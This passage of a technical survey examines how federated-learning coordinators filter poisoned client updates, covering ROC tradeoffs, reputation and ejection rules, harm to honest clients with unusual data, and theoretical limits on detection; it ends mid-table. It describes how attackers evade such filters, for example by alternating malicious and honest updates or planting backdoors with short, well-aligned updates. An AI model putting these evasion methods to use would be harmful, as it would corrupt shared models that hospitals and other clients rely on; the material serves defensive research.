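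Robust statistics can also cause a filter to miss attacks if it applies them in the wrong place. *FedLNS* (2026) uses medians and MADs to put the features of each client's normalisation layers on a common scale, which limits the influence of unusual clients. But it then scores each client by the median deviation across its features. If a third of a client's features had extreme values, this median would rise only to the 75th percentile of the remaining features' deviations. For normally distributed features, that is an increase from about 0.67 to 1.15 standard deviations.

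### The ROC curve and the cost of each error

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of malicious updates the filter catches against the share of honest updates it rejects, for every possible radius. The curve for a filter that rejects updates at random follows the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, and a better filter's curve bends towards the top left.

In the million-parameter example, an attacker who adds honest-looking noise and a shift of 0.065 has distances that average three standard deviations above the honest ones. Three points on the curve for this attack are:

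| λ | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% |

Papers often report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random malicious update scores higher than a random honest one. Here it is 98.3%, but even so, a coordinator who can tolerate only 0.13% false positives misses half of the attacks.

To choose a point, let π be the share of malicious clients, and let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of rejecting an honest update and accepting a malicious one. The expected cost per update is

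C_FP × (1 − π) × (false positive rate) + C_FN × π × (false negative rate).

The expected loss is lowest where the slope of the curve equals C_FP(1 − π)/(C_FN π). In the example with 10% malicious clients and equal weights on the two errors, the best λ is 2.23, which gives 1.3% false positives and 22% false negatives. If a missed attack has 20 times the weight of a false alarm, the best λ falls to 1.23, with 11% false positives and 4% false negatives.

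The curve applies to only one attack. An adaptive attacker who knows R can use a smaller shift, which lowers the whole curve. A coordinator should therefore compare several attacks before choosing a radius.

Some published defences lie below the diagonal. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, compared their own decentralised defence with two earlier ones on images of colon tissue. There were 20 clients, four of them malicious, and their data differed moderately. The results, averaged over five attacks, were:

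| Defence | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 39.3% | 1.1% |
| VBFL | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| LBFL | 57.6% | 76.5% |

LBFL caught the most attacks, but rejecting 76.5% of all updates at random would have caught more. Both earlier defences evaluate an update by how much it changes accuracy on a validator's private data. When each validator has a different mix of data, that change is a poor indicator of whether the sender is honest.

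Abed and colleagues argue that false positives are the more serious error when a defence excludes clients. Excluding a hospital removes its data from training, while an attacker who is missed still has to pass the filter in every round. The argument is weaker for backdoors. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor stays in honest clients' models for many rounds after the attackers have gone, so even a few missed updates can do lasting harm.

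### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a filter has 5% false positives and 20% false negatives. Among 100 clients with ten attackers, it flags on average eight attackers and 4.5 honest clients, so 64% of the flags are correct. With a single attacker, it flags on average 0.8 attackers and 4.95 honest clients, so only about 14% of the flags are correct. The share falls because there are now 99 honest clients per attacker instead of nine.

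If 0.01% of clients are malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical maximum for model poisoning in large systems, only about one flag in 600 would be correct. To make half of the flags correct with one attacker among 100 clients, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested clients were malicious. Over five test runs, one per attack, Abed and colleagues' system suspended 8 of 20 malicious clients and 4 of 80 honest ones, a precision of 67%. If only 1% of clients were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

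That precision may be acceptable for discarding an update for one round, since most rounds have plenty of other honest updates, but it is too low for accusing a client of an attack or removing it permanently.

### Repeated flags and ejection

False positives also accumulate over time. If a filter wrongly flags each honest client 1% of the time, independently in each round, a client has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of getting through 100 rounds without a flag. A rule that permanently removed clients after one flag would therefore remove about 63% of honest clients over those 100 rounds.

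Biswas and colleagues analyse a more patient rule for training without a central coordinator, in which each client exchanges models with a few neighbours. A client that receives a model searches for a small image patch that would trigger a backdoor. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar patch, and rejects the model if enough of them did. It also keeps a record of each neighbour:

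1. A neighbour starts as trusted.
2. After two rejections in a row, it becomes suspected, and the client ignores its models.
3. One more rejection in the next three rounds ejects the neighbour permanently. Otherwise it becomes trusted again.

If the chance of rejection in any round is p, independent of other rounds, the probability that a particular run of rounds leads to ejection is

π(p) = p² × [1 − (1 − p)³].

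The first factor is the chance of two rejections in a row, and the second is the chance of at least one more in the next three rounds. On CIFAR-10, p was 1.1% for honest neighbours, so π(p) is about four in a million. Fifty rounds contain 48 possible starting points, so an honest neighbour has at most a 0.02% chance of ejection. Ejecting neighbours at their first rejection would raise that chance to 42%.

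The filter missed 20% of malicious models, so p is 80% for an attacker and π(p) is 63%. The simplest bound in the paper puts an attacker's chance of surviving 50 rounds at 33.7% at most. That figure is high only because the bound counts a limited set of rejection patterns, and a tighter bound puts the chance below 0.01%.

In practice, rejections are not independent between rounds. Biswas and colleagues measured a correlation from one round to the next of 0.09 for honest neighbours and 0.31 for attackers, and found that both error probabilities stayed under 1%. For honest neighbours, the correlation raises the chance that a second rejection immediately follows a first from 1.1% to about 10%, and the risk of ejection within 50 rounds from 0.02% to about 0.6%. If the filter rejects an honest client with unusual data in 20% of rounds, that client has a roughly even chance of ejection within 50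 rounds.

An attacker can also evade the rule by alternating malicious and honest models, since it will then almost never be rejected twice in a row. On these figures, about one in five of its malicious models would get through. Counting rejections over a longer window, such as five in any 20 rounds, would catch this attacker but would take longer to remove an ordinary one.

Abed and colleagues use temporary suspensions instead. Each client has a reputation R that starts at 0.5 and changes after every round to 0.9R + 0.1 if its update passes or 0.9R − 0.1 if it fails. If R falls below 0.1, the system suspends the client for five rounds, then resets R to 0.5. Further suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds. A new client is suspended after three failures in a row, and a client with a perfect reputation of 1 after six. The system permanently removes a client only for violations that other clients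 can prove from published records, such as submitting an exact copy of someone else's update.

### How strong an attack must be before the filter catches it

Suspensions in this system depend on two geometric tests. Each update goes to four to six other clients, who compare it with the updates they already hold. They measure the update's length in each of the model's four layers and flag a layer if its length is more than 2.5 times or less than 0.1 times the median. A client votes to reject the update if at least two layers are flagged or if its cosine with the median update is below −0.1. The cosine test catches attackers who reverse their updates without changing the length.

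Abed and colleagues tested the filter against attackers who added random noise to every parameter. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the noise had standard deviation σ:

| σ | Malicious updates blocked | Honest updates blocked | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2% | 0.3% | 74.65% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.4% | 74.61% |
| 0.002 | 13% | 0.1% | 76.26% |
| 0.004 | 93% | 0.3% | 76.81% |
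| 0.008 | 100% | 0.3% | 77.15% |

Detection jumps from 13% to 93% when the noise doubles. The change is so abrupt because random noise in 1.66 million parameters lies in a thin shell. Its length is almost the same every time, about 2.6 at σ = 0.002 and 5.2 at σ = 0.004, so nearly all the noisy updates cross the limit at about the same noise level. The limit is still generous, since a layer of typical length passes until the noise is about 2.3 times as long as the honest part of the update.

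Accuracy was lowest where the filter caught almost nothing and highest where it caught everything. Abed and colleagues conclude that noise below the detection threshold does little harm, because averaging over 16 honest clients absorbs it. They point out that an undefended model did no worse when the noise doubled from 0.002 to 0.004.

The conclusion is probably too strong. The system reached 77.59% accuracy with no attack, three points higher than at the two weakest noise levels. Some of that gap may be variation between training runs, since accuracy rose by 1.65 points between σ = 0.001 and 0.002 while the filter blocked only a few more updates. Random noise is also unusually easy to tolerate because it mostly cancels in the average, unlike a shift that all the attackers share.

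The filter missed nearly all the malicious updates from three better-informed attacks. It blocked none from A Little Is Enough, which stays within the normal spread of honest updates, 5% from Min-Max and 7.5% from Fang. Updates from A Little Is Enough had an average cosine of 0.69 with the median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so a stricter cosine test would have rejected honest clients first. Accuracy under the three attacks stayed between 76.2% and 76.8%, but Abed and colleagues warn that the harm grows with the share of attackers.

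They also acknowledge that the filter fails once half of the clients are malicious. With eight of 20 clients reversing their updates, accuracy was 77.6% and the filter rejected 11% of honest updates. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2% and the filter rejected 96% of honest updates. A client can also avoid detection by copying another's update and altering it slightly, although this caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

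Excluding clients can push a system towards the majority limit. In one test with 20 clients, six voted dishonestly and four others sent Fang updates. The system removed all six dishonest voters, but it also suspended four honest clients and missed all four poisoners. The poisoners' share of the clients rose from 20% to 40%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

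## When honest clients hold unusual data

Most of the calculations so far assume that all honest clients have the same expected update and differ only by random noise. Clients with different kinds of data have different expected updates, and this difference remains however many examples each client has.

### Why honest updates spread apart

Suppose all clients' examples of a given class look alike, but the clients hold the classes in different proportions. This is called label skew. Let g_c be the average update that examples of class c would produce, and let p_ic be the share of class c in client i's data. As Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *FUSE*, client i's expected update after one training step is

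Σ p_ic g_c

where the sum runs over the classes. A client with only 3s and a client with only 7s therefore send different vectors even if both have a million examples. With ten classes, these differences lie in at most nine directions, because each client's shares add up to 1. Concentrating variation in so few directions lowers the effective dimension and thickens the shell of honest distances.

An honest client can also be an outlier because of how much data it has. A client with few examples sends a noisier update, while one with many takes more steps in each pass through its data and can move further from the starting model. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models on medical data divided by the institution that collected them. For heart disease, the smallest of four hospitals, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates. For skin lesions and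 breast cancer, larger institutions tended to send more distant updates.

Longer local training also lets each client move further towards the model that suits its own data. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, suggest that this makes updates larger and more varied, which would give attackers more room to avoid detection.

In the million-parameter example, suppose one honest client's expected update lies 0.5 from the overall mean. Its updates typically lie √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118 from the centre, so a ball of radius 1.002 rejects them in practically every round. Widening the radius to 1.118 accepts about half of them. But although the honest client needs extra room in only one direction, the wider ball lets an attacker with honest-looking noise add a shift of 0.5, nearly eight times the earlier limit of 0.065, in any direction.

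### The Dirichlet parameter

Researchers usually create label skew by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients. For each class, they draw the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random fractions that add up to 1. A large value of its parameter α gives every client a similar share, while a small value gives most of the class to a few clients.

Another version draws each client's mix of classes instead. With ten classes, the chance that two random examples from the same client have the same label is then (α + 1)/(10α + 1):

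| α | Chance that two of a client's examples share a label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 11% |
| no skew | 10% |

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found that smaller values of α generally made models more vulnerable to poisoning. But α describes only how labels are divided among clients, not differences within a class, such as when two hospitals photograph the same disease with different cameras.

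### Widening the ball in PVBRF-ID

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured how much a tight ball harms clients with unusual data. They simulated ten oilfield sites that jointly train a small network (2,319 parameters) to recognise normal traffic and 14 kinds of cyberattack. With public traffic data and α = 0.5, each site held 6,572 to 38,532 records, and attacks made up 14% to 95% of its traffic.

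The coordinator computes a reference update r from a root dataset of 1,500 records. It accepts an update u if

‖u‖ ≤ κ‖r‖ and cos(u, r) ≥ −0.3.

This method checks that an update lies within a ball around zero and loosely checks its direction. In the full protocol, two servers perform both checks without either seeing the update.

The table compares four values of κ with Multi-Krum, which accepted seven of the ten updates in every round. "Typical" sites are the third of sites whose mix of classes is closest to the root dataset's, and "atypical" sites are the third whose mix is furthest from it. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over all 15 classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one. The last column shows results when two sites reverse their updates and multiply them by four.

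| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Atypical sites accepted | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| κ = 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| κ = 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| κ = 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 | 0.686 |

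At the tightest bound, the filter rejected about two thirds of the updates from atypical sites. The overall score fell by only 0.02, so a coordinator who watched only that score might not notice the rejections.

The bound was also hard to calibrate. In the first six rounds of one attack-free run, no honest update was longer than 2.07 times the reference. With a bound of 2.5, the filter still rejected 9.2% of honest updates across the full runs. The direction check accounts for less than one percentage point of that, so honest updates must have been longer relative to the reference in later rounds or other runs.

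Loosening the bound did not weaken the defense against reversed updates, because the direction check still rejects them. It does help attackers whose updates pass both checks. Suppose three of the ten sites are malicious and send updates of the maximum length, while the filter rejects honest updates at the rates in the table. The attackers can move the average by up to 0.65‖r‖ at κ = 1.5, 0.80‖r‖ at 2.5 and 1.06‖r‖ at 3.5. This maximum shift grows more slowly than κ because a tight bound also removes honest updates that would dilute the attack.

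Aljumaily and colleagues tested such attackers at κ = 3.5. Three sites pushed the model backwards with updates at 95% of the maximum length, just inside the direction limit, and the filter never rejected them. Macro-F1 fell to 0.571, compared with 0.046 for plain averaging. Clipping the accepted updates to the length of r raised macro-F1 to 0.641 under attack but lowered it by 0.011 when there was no attack. Multi-Krum scored 0.693, but this attack was not designed to evade Multi-Krum.

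The looser bound also let through a backdoor whose updates two sites had multiplied by three. The resulting model classified 87.2% of attack traffic containing the trigger as normal. Clipping reduced this to 4.8%, but the same backdoor without the multiplication succeeded 99.3% of the time even with clipping. This is probably because the filter rejected many of the longer updates and clipping shrank those that passed, while the ordinary backdoor's updates were short and well aligned with the reference, so they passed in every round.

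Tightening the direction check involves the same tradeoff. Requiring a cosine of at least 0 raised macro-F1 against the three adaptive attackers from 0.571 to 0.640, but it also raised the share of honest updates rejected in attack-free runs from 0.9% to 16.5%. That share reached 32% to 33% in rounds 20 to 30. A plausible cause of the late rejections is that the clients' shared direction fades as the model converges, leaving mostly the differences between sites. Aljumaily and colleagues instead attribute them to honest updates becoming more aligned with the reference, but better alignment should have reduced rejections.

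### When both error rates rise

More skew can make both false positives and false negatives more common at the same threshold. For example, in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi divided handwritten digits among 50 clients. Ten of these clients trained with every label raised by one, so 3s became 4s and 9s became 0s. Ten of the 50 clients took part in each round.

Their filter adds each update to the current model and measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 validation images. It rejects the update if this change is more than 3.5 scaled MADs below the round's median. A second test uses the update's length and its cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median, which must be at least 0.1 for an update of ordinary length.

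| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates accepted | 4.18% | 11.45% |
| Honest updates accepted | 90.30% | 76.90% |
| Final accuracy with the filter | 98.37% | 95.25% |
| Final accuracy with trust weights only | 98.41% | 96.43% |

Both error rates more than doubled. When a fifth of the clients were attackers, about 71% of rejections were correct at α = 0.5, but only 49% were correct at α = 0.1.

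The last row comes from a version that accepts every update and weights it by the client's trust score, which depends partly on past behaviour. At α = 0.5, every attacker ended with a lower trust score than every honest client, and so had less weight in the average. With severe skew, weighting worked slightly better than rejection. Weighting would be a poor substitute for rejection where acceptance itself has consequences, such as payment for a client's contribution. Shrestha and Joshi tested only persistent label flipping, and their totals do not show which honest clients the filter rejected.

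With backdoors, malicious updates can even be less distant than honest ones. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and α = 0.3. One client planted a backdoor triggered by a small pattern of pixels. Averaged over the rounds, its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. They also did not stand out when the last layer's weights were projected onto their two main directions of variation. The honest clients that detectors flagged most often had long and variable updates.

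A limit on update length would have rejected many honest clients before it rejected this attacker. The experiment had only one malicious client and one kind of trigger, so it doesn't show that backdoored updates are usually shorter than honest ones. But the honest updates varied enough in length to hide a backdoored one, even though the attacker made no special effort to evade detection.

### What the model loses

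Unusual clients often have examples that no other client has. In the oilfield experiments, one site training alone detected 73% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder intercepts traffic between two devices, while the jointly trained model detected all of them. For password attacks, the rate rose from 38% to 61%. Aljumaily and colleagues argue that Multi-Krum excludes the sites with rare attacks, whose data the others most need. Multi-Krum's 40.7% acceptance rate for atypical sites makes this plausible, but they did not report its detection rate for each attack.

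Large clients can lose influence too. In the skin-lesion data, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. With all six centres honest, the coordinate-wise median gave that centre about half the influence it would have had under an equal split, and the geometric median gave it slightly less. The smallest centre gained influence, and the geometric median raised accuracy on that centre's images from 76.6% to 91.3%. But balanced accuracy over all centres, which gives each disease equal weight, fell from 49.6% under plain averaging to 44.2%. A filter can therefore help one minority while making the shared model worse overall.

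Malkani also separated the loss of a client's data from the damage done by its attack, by pairing each attacked run with a matching run that left the attacker out. Removing the large skin-lesion centre lowered performance by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under the two medians, the trimmed mean and repeated clipping around an estimated centre. When the centre took part and attacked, performance fell only a further 2.3 to 3.8 points. A filter that wrongly excluded this centre could therefore do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

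The shared model also becomes less accurate for excluded clients, because it no longer learns from data like theirs. In the worst heart-disease case, leaving out a hospital lowered the model's accuracy on that hospital's patients by 34.4 points.

Average accuracy can also hide harm to a client that the filter never excludes. One attack on the heart-disease model kept every entry of its update within one standard deviation of the honest mean. It barely changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median, so the defence made that hospital more vulnerable. Coordinators should therefore measure accuracy for each client or, if privacy prevents this, for each important group of data.

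### Several clusters instead of one ball

If honest clients fall into distinct groups, the coordinator can draw a small ball around each group. Suppose half the clients in the million-parameter example have means 0.5 to one side of the overall mean, and the other half have means 0.5 to the opposite side. One ball needs a radius of about 1.12 to reach both groups. Two balls of radius 1.002, one centred on each group, accept nearly all the honest updates and limit a noisy attacker to a shift of about 0.065 from either group's mean.

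A coordinator that clusters updates must decide which clusters are honest. Updates from ten hospitals treating a rare disease can form a cluster as tight as updates from ten colluding attackers. Keeping only the largest cluster would discard the hospitals' updates along with the attackers', while keeping every cluster would let the attack through. Methods that always split updates into two clusters and reject the smaller one also discard honest updates when nobody attacks.

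Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, use a few clients that the coordinator knows to be honest:

1. Project all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. Set a linking distance ε from the distances between known honest clients. Use DBSCAN, an algorithm that links nearby points into clusters and labels isolated points as noise.
3. Keep the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the one closest to them, along with the isolated points.
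4. Train a small network to generate artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster.
5. Cluster again, so that the artificial points can act as bridges to isolated honest updates. Average only the real updates in the honest cluster.

Attackers can also link their updates to the cluster through a chain of updates, each within ε of the next. The method therefore also requires every update in the cluster to be within 3ε of a known honest client's update, which excludes honest clients whose updates are unlike any of the known ones. A larger ε keeps more of the isolated honest updates, but it reduced accuracy under attacks that stay close to honest updates.

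With 60% of clients malicious, the full method kept CIFAR-10 accuracy above 80% under three attacks. Removing the bridges made little difference in the one test of this, a news-recommendation task with 10% malicious clients. Performance fell by about 0.1 points without the bridges, compared with 0.7 points without the projection, so a coordinator could reasonably start without the generator.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that hides its change in the directions the projection discards, and accuracy stayed at 94.7% with 60% malicious clients. But the attack was fairly mild, since even plain averaging reached 95.5% with 10% malicious clients.

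### Readmitting rejected updates

*FedDLAD*, by Ding, Yang and Huang, reconsiders the clients it initially rejects. The coordinator first divides clients into trusted and untrusted groups using a connectivity-based outlier factor, which measures how well each model is connected to its neighbours. It then applies the interquartile rule to every entry of every update and reverses the sign of outlying entries. Finally, it averages the trusted updates and readmits the untrusted updates closest in direction to this average, provided that their cosine with it is positive.

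They tested each stage on three image datasets, with 20% of clients planting a backdoor. The averages were:

| Stages used | Backdoor success, skewed data | Accuracy, skewed data | Backdoor success, even data | Accuracy, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier factor | 77.3% | 83.0% | 0.4% | 86.2% |
| With sign reversal | 3.9% | 83.5% | 0.4% | 86.2% |
| With readmission | 2.9% | 84.8% | 0.7% | 87.4% |

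The outlier factor worked almost perfectly on even data but failed on skewed data, where most of the benefit came from sign reversal. Readmission raised accuracy by a little over one point in both settings. If it mainly brought back clients with unusual data, the gain should have been larger on skewed data.

That result fits how readmission works, since it favours rejected clients whose updates agree with the accepted ones. A client with a rare class may disagree with them and stay out. Sign reversal can also harm unusual clients that are readmitted. If a rare disease produces an outlying entry in one hospital's update, reversing that entry's sign pushes the model in the opposite direction from what the hospital's data support. Readmission is most useful for recovering ordinary clients that the first test rejected by mistake.

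### Changing the comparison

A coordinator can keep unusual clients by clipping their updates instead of rejecting them. In Malkani's runs without attackers, repeated clipping around an estimated centre scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on skin lesions and breast cancer, and 2.5 points higher on heart disease. Clipping still reduces the influence of the most distant honest clients, and it leaves attackers some influence.

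Gangwal and colleagues compare each client's update with its own previous one, so a hospital with unusual patients can differ from the others without being flagged, as long as its updates stay consistent. The method performed steadily across different levels of skew, but it needs clients that return often, and it misses consistent attackers, such as those who always flip the same labels.

FUSE replaces the ball with a cone, the set of non-negative combinations of several reference updates. It was designed for training that deliberately favours badly served clients by multiplying each client's update by a power of its loss. An honest client with unusual data then sends a long update, which the coordinator cannot distinguish from malicious amplification by length alone. The coordinator computes one reference update per class from 20 trusted examples and finds the combination closest to each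 client's update. It rejects updates that need unusually large coefficients, then those that fit worst.

On CIFAR-10 with α = 1, FUSE kept 73.9% accuracy under the worst of seven attacks, compared with 43.8% for the best competing defence. Across four datasets, it rejected at most 9.7% of honest updates from high-loss clients. FUSE needs trusted examples of every class, and these are hardest to obtain for rare classes. Its guarantees also assume that all clients' examples of a class look alike. In every round, it rejects as many updates as it is allowed to, so it discards honest updates even when nobody attacks.

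In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), each client trains its own final layer, and the coordinator robustly combines only updates to the earlier layers. The error bound for this method has no permanent term for differences between clients, whereas the bound for a single model shared by everyone always has one. However, the method doesn't produce one complete model to distribute, and a new client needs its own data to train a final layer.

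## Why no filter can be perfectly accurate

Better centres, thresholds and clusters reduce a filter's errors but cannot eliminate them. Several independent arguments show why, though each applies only to systems that meet its assumptions.

### Overlapping distributions

Suppose honest updates follow a distribution P and malicious ones follow a distribution Q. A filter accepts the updates in some region A and rejects the rest. Its false positive rate is 1 − P(A) and its false negative rate is Q(A), so the two rates add up to

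1 − [P(A) − Q(A)].

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same region. The difference in brackets can't exceed it, so

false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

This completes the proof, which also covers filters that make random choices, since these only switch between fixed regions. The best possible filter accepts an update wherever the honest density is higher than the malicious one, and it reaches the bound.

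For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the best boundary is halfway between the means:

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Each error rate | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.05 |

Moving the boundary cannot bring the sum below the value in the last column.

The bound depends on what the filter measures, because reducing an update to a distance can increase the overlap between honest and malicious updates but cannot decrease it. In the million-parameter example, a noisy attacker's shift of 0.065 raises the distance by about three standard deviations, so the error rates of any filter that uses only distances add up to at least 0.13. For a filter that measures updates along the direction of the shift, where the means are 65 standard deviations apart, the minimum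 total is practically zero.

The argument also assumes that the filter judges each update alone. If ten clients send the same vector, each copy may look honest, but ten identical vectors with a million entries don't occur by chance. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes a less obvious case, in which a fixed threshold on the local outlier factor could not identify all the malicious clients in one pass. The paper proposes removing the clearest outliers and recalculating the scores, which exposes attackers that had looked less isolated because other malicious clients were near them. This extracts more information from the same round, but honest and malicious clients can still overlap.

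### Every usable region contains harmful points

The overlap bound treats Q as given, but an adaptive attacker chooses it. The question is then whether a filter's acceptance region can exclude all harmful points.

If honest updates vary normally with standard deviation σ along a direction in which moving the model does harm, about 1% of them lie more than 2.33σ beyond the mean in that direction. A filter whose accepted region stopped short of 2.33σ would reject more than 1% of honest updates, so a filter that rejects at most 1% must accept some points at least that far out. This is true whether the region is a ball, a cone or a shape learned by a neural network.

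With σ = 0.001, as in the million-parameter example, the unavoidable distance is only 0.0023, but a ball of radius 1.002 accepts points about 430 times as far away. A better-shaped region could close most of that gap, though less of it in directions where honest clients differ a lot. In the earlier example with half the variance in 100 directions, the unavoidable distance along one of those directions is about 0.16.

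Keeping the boundary secret or changing it at random doesn't remove the problem. Updates more than 1σ beyond the mean make up 15.9% of all honest updates. A filter that rejects 1% of all honest updates can reject at most 6.3% of these, so it accepts at least 93.7% of them on average.

The errors in honest clients' updates mostly cancel out in the average, while those that colluding attackers introduce add up. A malicious update that passes the filter is still close to honest ones, which limits the damage it can do on its own.

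### The same update with different intentions

A client's update depends only on the current model, the client's data and the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, so clients with different motives can send the same update. Suppose staff at one clinic misread a coding manual and label a harmless condition as cancer, while another clinic applies the same wrong labels to the same kind of images to sabotage the model. If their data and random choices match, their updates are identical. The total variation distance between the distributions of their updates is then zero, and no filter can do better than rejecting updates at random.

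The two clinics' updates also do the same harm. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studied attackers who train on deliberately mislabelled data, and found that even a small percentage of them can substantially reduce accuracy. A coordinator who only wants to protect the model could reasonably reject both updates. Intent matters when the coordinator decides whether to ban a clinic or help it correct its labels.

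Some methods try to separate malicious clients from honest ones by assuming that they behave differently. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) distinguishes malicious clients from merely unreliable ones. It assumes that malicious clients attack in every round and are outnumbered by the rest. In its label-flipping attack, a client relabels every example of one class as another and leaves the other classes alone. An honest hospital whose software always swaps two diagnostic codes could fit that description. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against label flipping, relies on a gap in accuracy between honest and flipped data. Honest labelling mistakes would produce a similar gap, and the paper also lists severe, persistent differences between clients as a limit of the method.

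Some tasks have no agreed correct label. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* gives the example of content moderation, where people disagree about which words are abusive. A user who wants to bias the model can hand over their whole dataset, prove that every calculation was correct, and insist that the labels are sincere. Rejecting that user as an outlier may mean rejecting a minority's point of view.

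### When half the clients are malicious

Once attackers make up half of the clients, a filter cannot identify the honest half from the updates alone. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same problem for data points, where the fake half can match the real half in everything but its mean.

Filter designers generally accept this limit. Hallaji and colleagues assume that malicious clients are always outnumbered. The peer-to-peer filter of Abed and colleagues collapsed when 10 of its 20 clients were malicious.

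Similar ambiguities cause errors even when far fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Suppose a coordinator knows that ten of 100 clients are malicious, and sees 90 clients send 0 and ten send 1. The ten that sent 1 may be the attackers, in which case the honest average is 0. Or they may be honest clients with unusual data, and the attackers are among the 90 that sent 0, in which case the honest average is 10/90, or about 0.11. A filter that rejects the ten outliers makes no mistakes in the first case, but in the second it rejects 11% of the honest clients and accepts every attacker.

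*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* states that when f of n clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between honest clients. With 100 clients, that factor is 0.11 for 10 malicious clients and 0.67 for 40. The limit is zero only if the honest clients all agree.

Charikar and colleagues also showed that when most of the data is bad, an algorithm can often still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a fifth of the points are real, the list may need about five entries, since the bad points could form four other groups of the same size that look just as plausible. The algorithm can then use a few trusted examples to pick out the right answer, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. This helps explain how FLTrust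 could withstand a malicious majority with fewer than 100 trusted examples.

The listed answers are only approximate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the earlier proofs cannot guarantee high accuracy for any answer on the list. Trusted examples can't fix that if they only choose between the entries. One of the key results of Charikar and colleagues also requires at least as many samples as dimensions. A round with 50 clients and a million parameters falls far short of this, so a coordinator would first need to reduce the updates to a few informative features.

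### Noise that protects privacy

The random noise that clients add to protect their data also hides evidence of an attack. *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning* (Palanciyan, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, derives a limit on detection from this conflict.

The derivation uses mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Let D be 0 for an honest client and 1 for a malicious one, let X be the client's update before noise, and let Z = X + Y be the message after adding noise Y. Under the privacy rule, Z may reveal at most δ bits about X.

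1. The noise does not depend on whether the client is honest, so Z can reveal something about D only through X. It therefore reveals at most δ bits about D.
2. If honest and malicious clients are equally likely, the detector starts with one bit of uncertainty. At least 1 − δ bits remain after it has seen Z.
3. According to Fano's inequality, a detector that is wrong with probability p leaves at most H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of uncertainty. So H(p) must be at least 1 − δ.

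For δ = 0.1, H(p) must be at least 0.9, so the error probability p is at least 31.6%. If the two groups are equally likely, p is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, so their sum is at least 0.63. The lowest possible sum for two normal distributions one standard deviation apart is about the same.

Detection is hardest when there are equal numbers of honest and malicious clients. If only 10% of clients are malicious, accepting every client gives an error rate of 10%. By the same argument, 0.1 bit of information cannot reduce this error rate below about 7%.

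A limit of 0.1 bit is also very strict for a neural network. If an update were a single normally distributed number, the noise would need about 6.7 times the number's variance. But the limit applies to the whole message, so for an update with a million independent entries of equal variance, the noise in each entry would need about 7.2 million times that entry's variance. If the designer allowed 0.1 bit for each entry, the message could reveal up to 100,000 bits in total, and the bound would no longer rule out perfect detection.

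Palanciyan notes that the privacy noise hides attackers less well if their updates vary more than honest ones. With ten times the variance, the lower bound on the error falls from 32% to about 6%. The noise then no longer rules out an error rate that low, but an actual detector may still do worse.

### What happens over many messages

The thesis derives the bound for one message, but a client usually sends many. If the noise in each message is independent, k messages can reveal up to kδ bits about whether the client is honest. The table shows how the bound changes with k for δ = 0.1. The last column shows the best detector's error when honest and malicious messages follow normal distributions with means 0.77 standard deviations apart. At that separation, each message on its own reveals 0.1 bit.

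| Messages | Lower bound on error | Error for the normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
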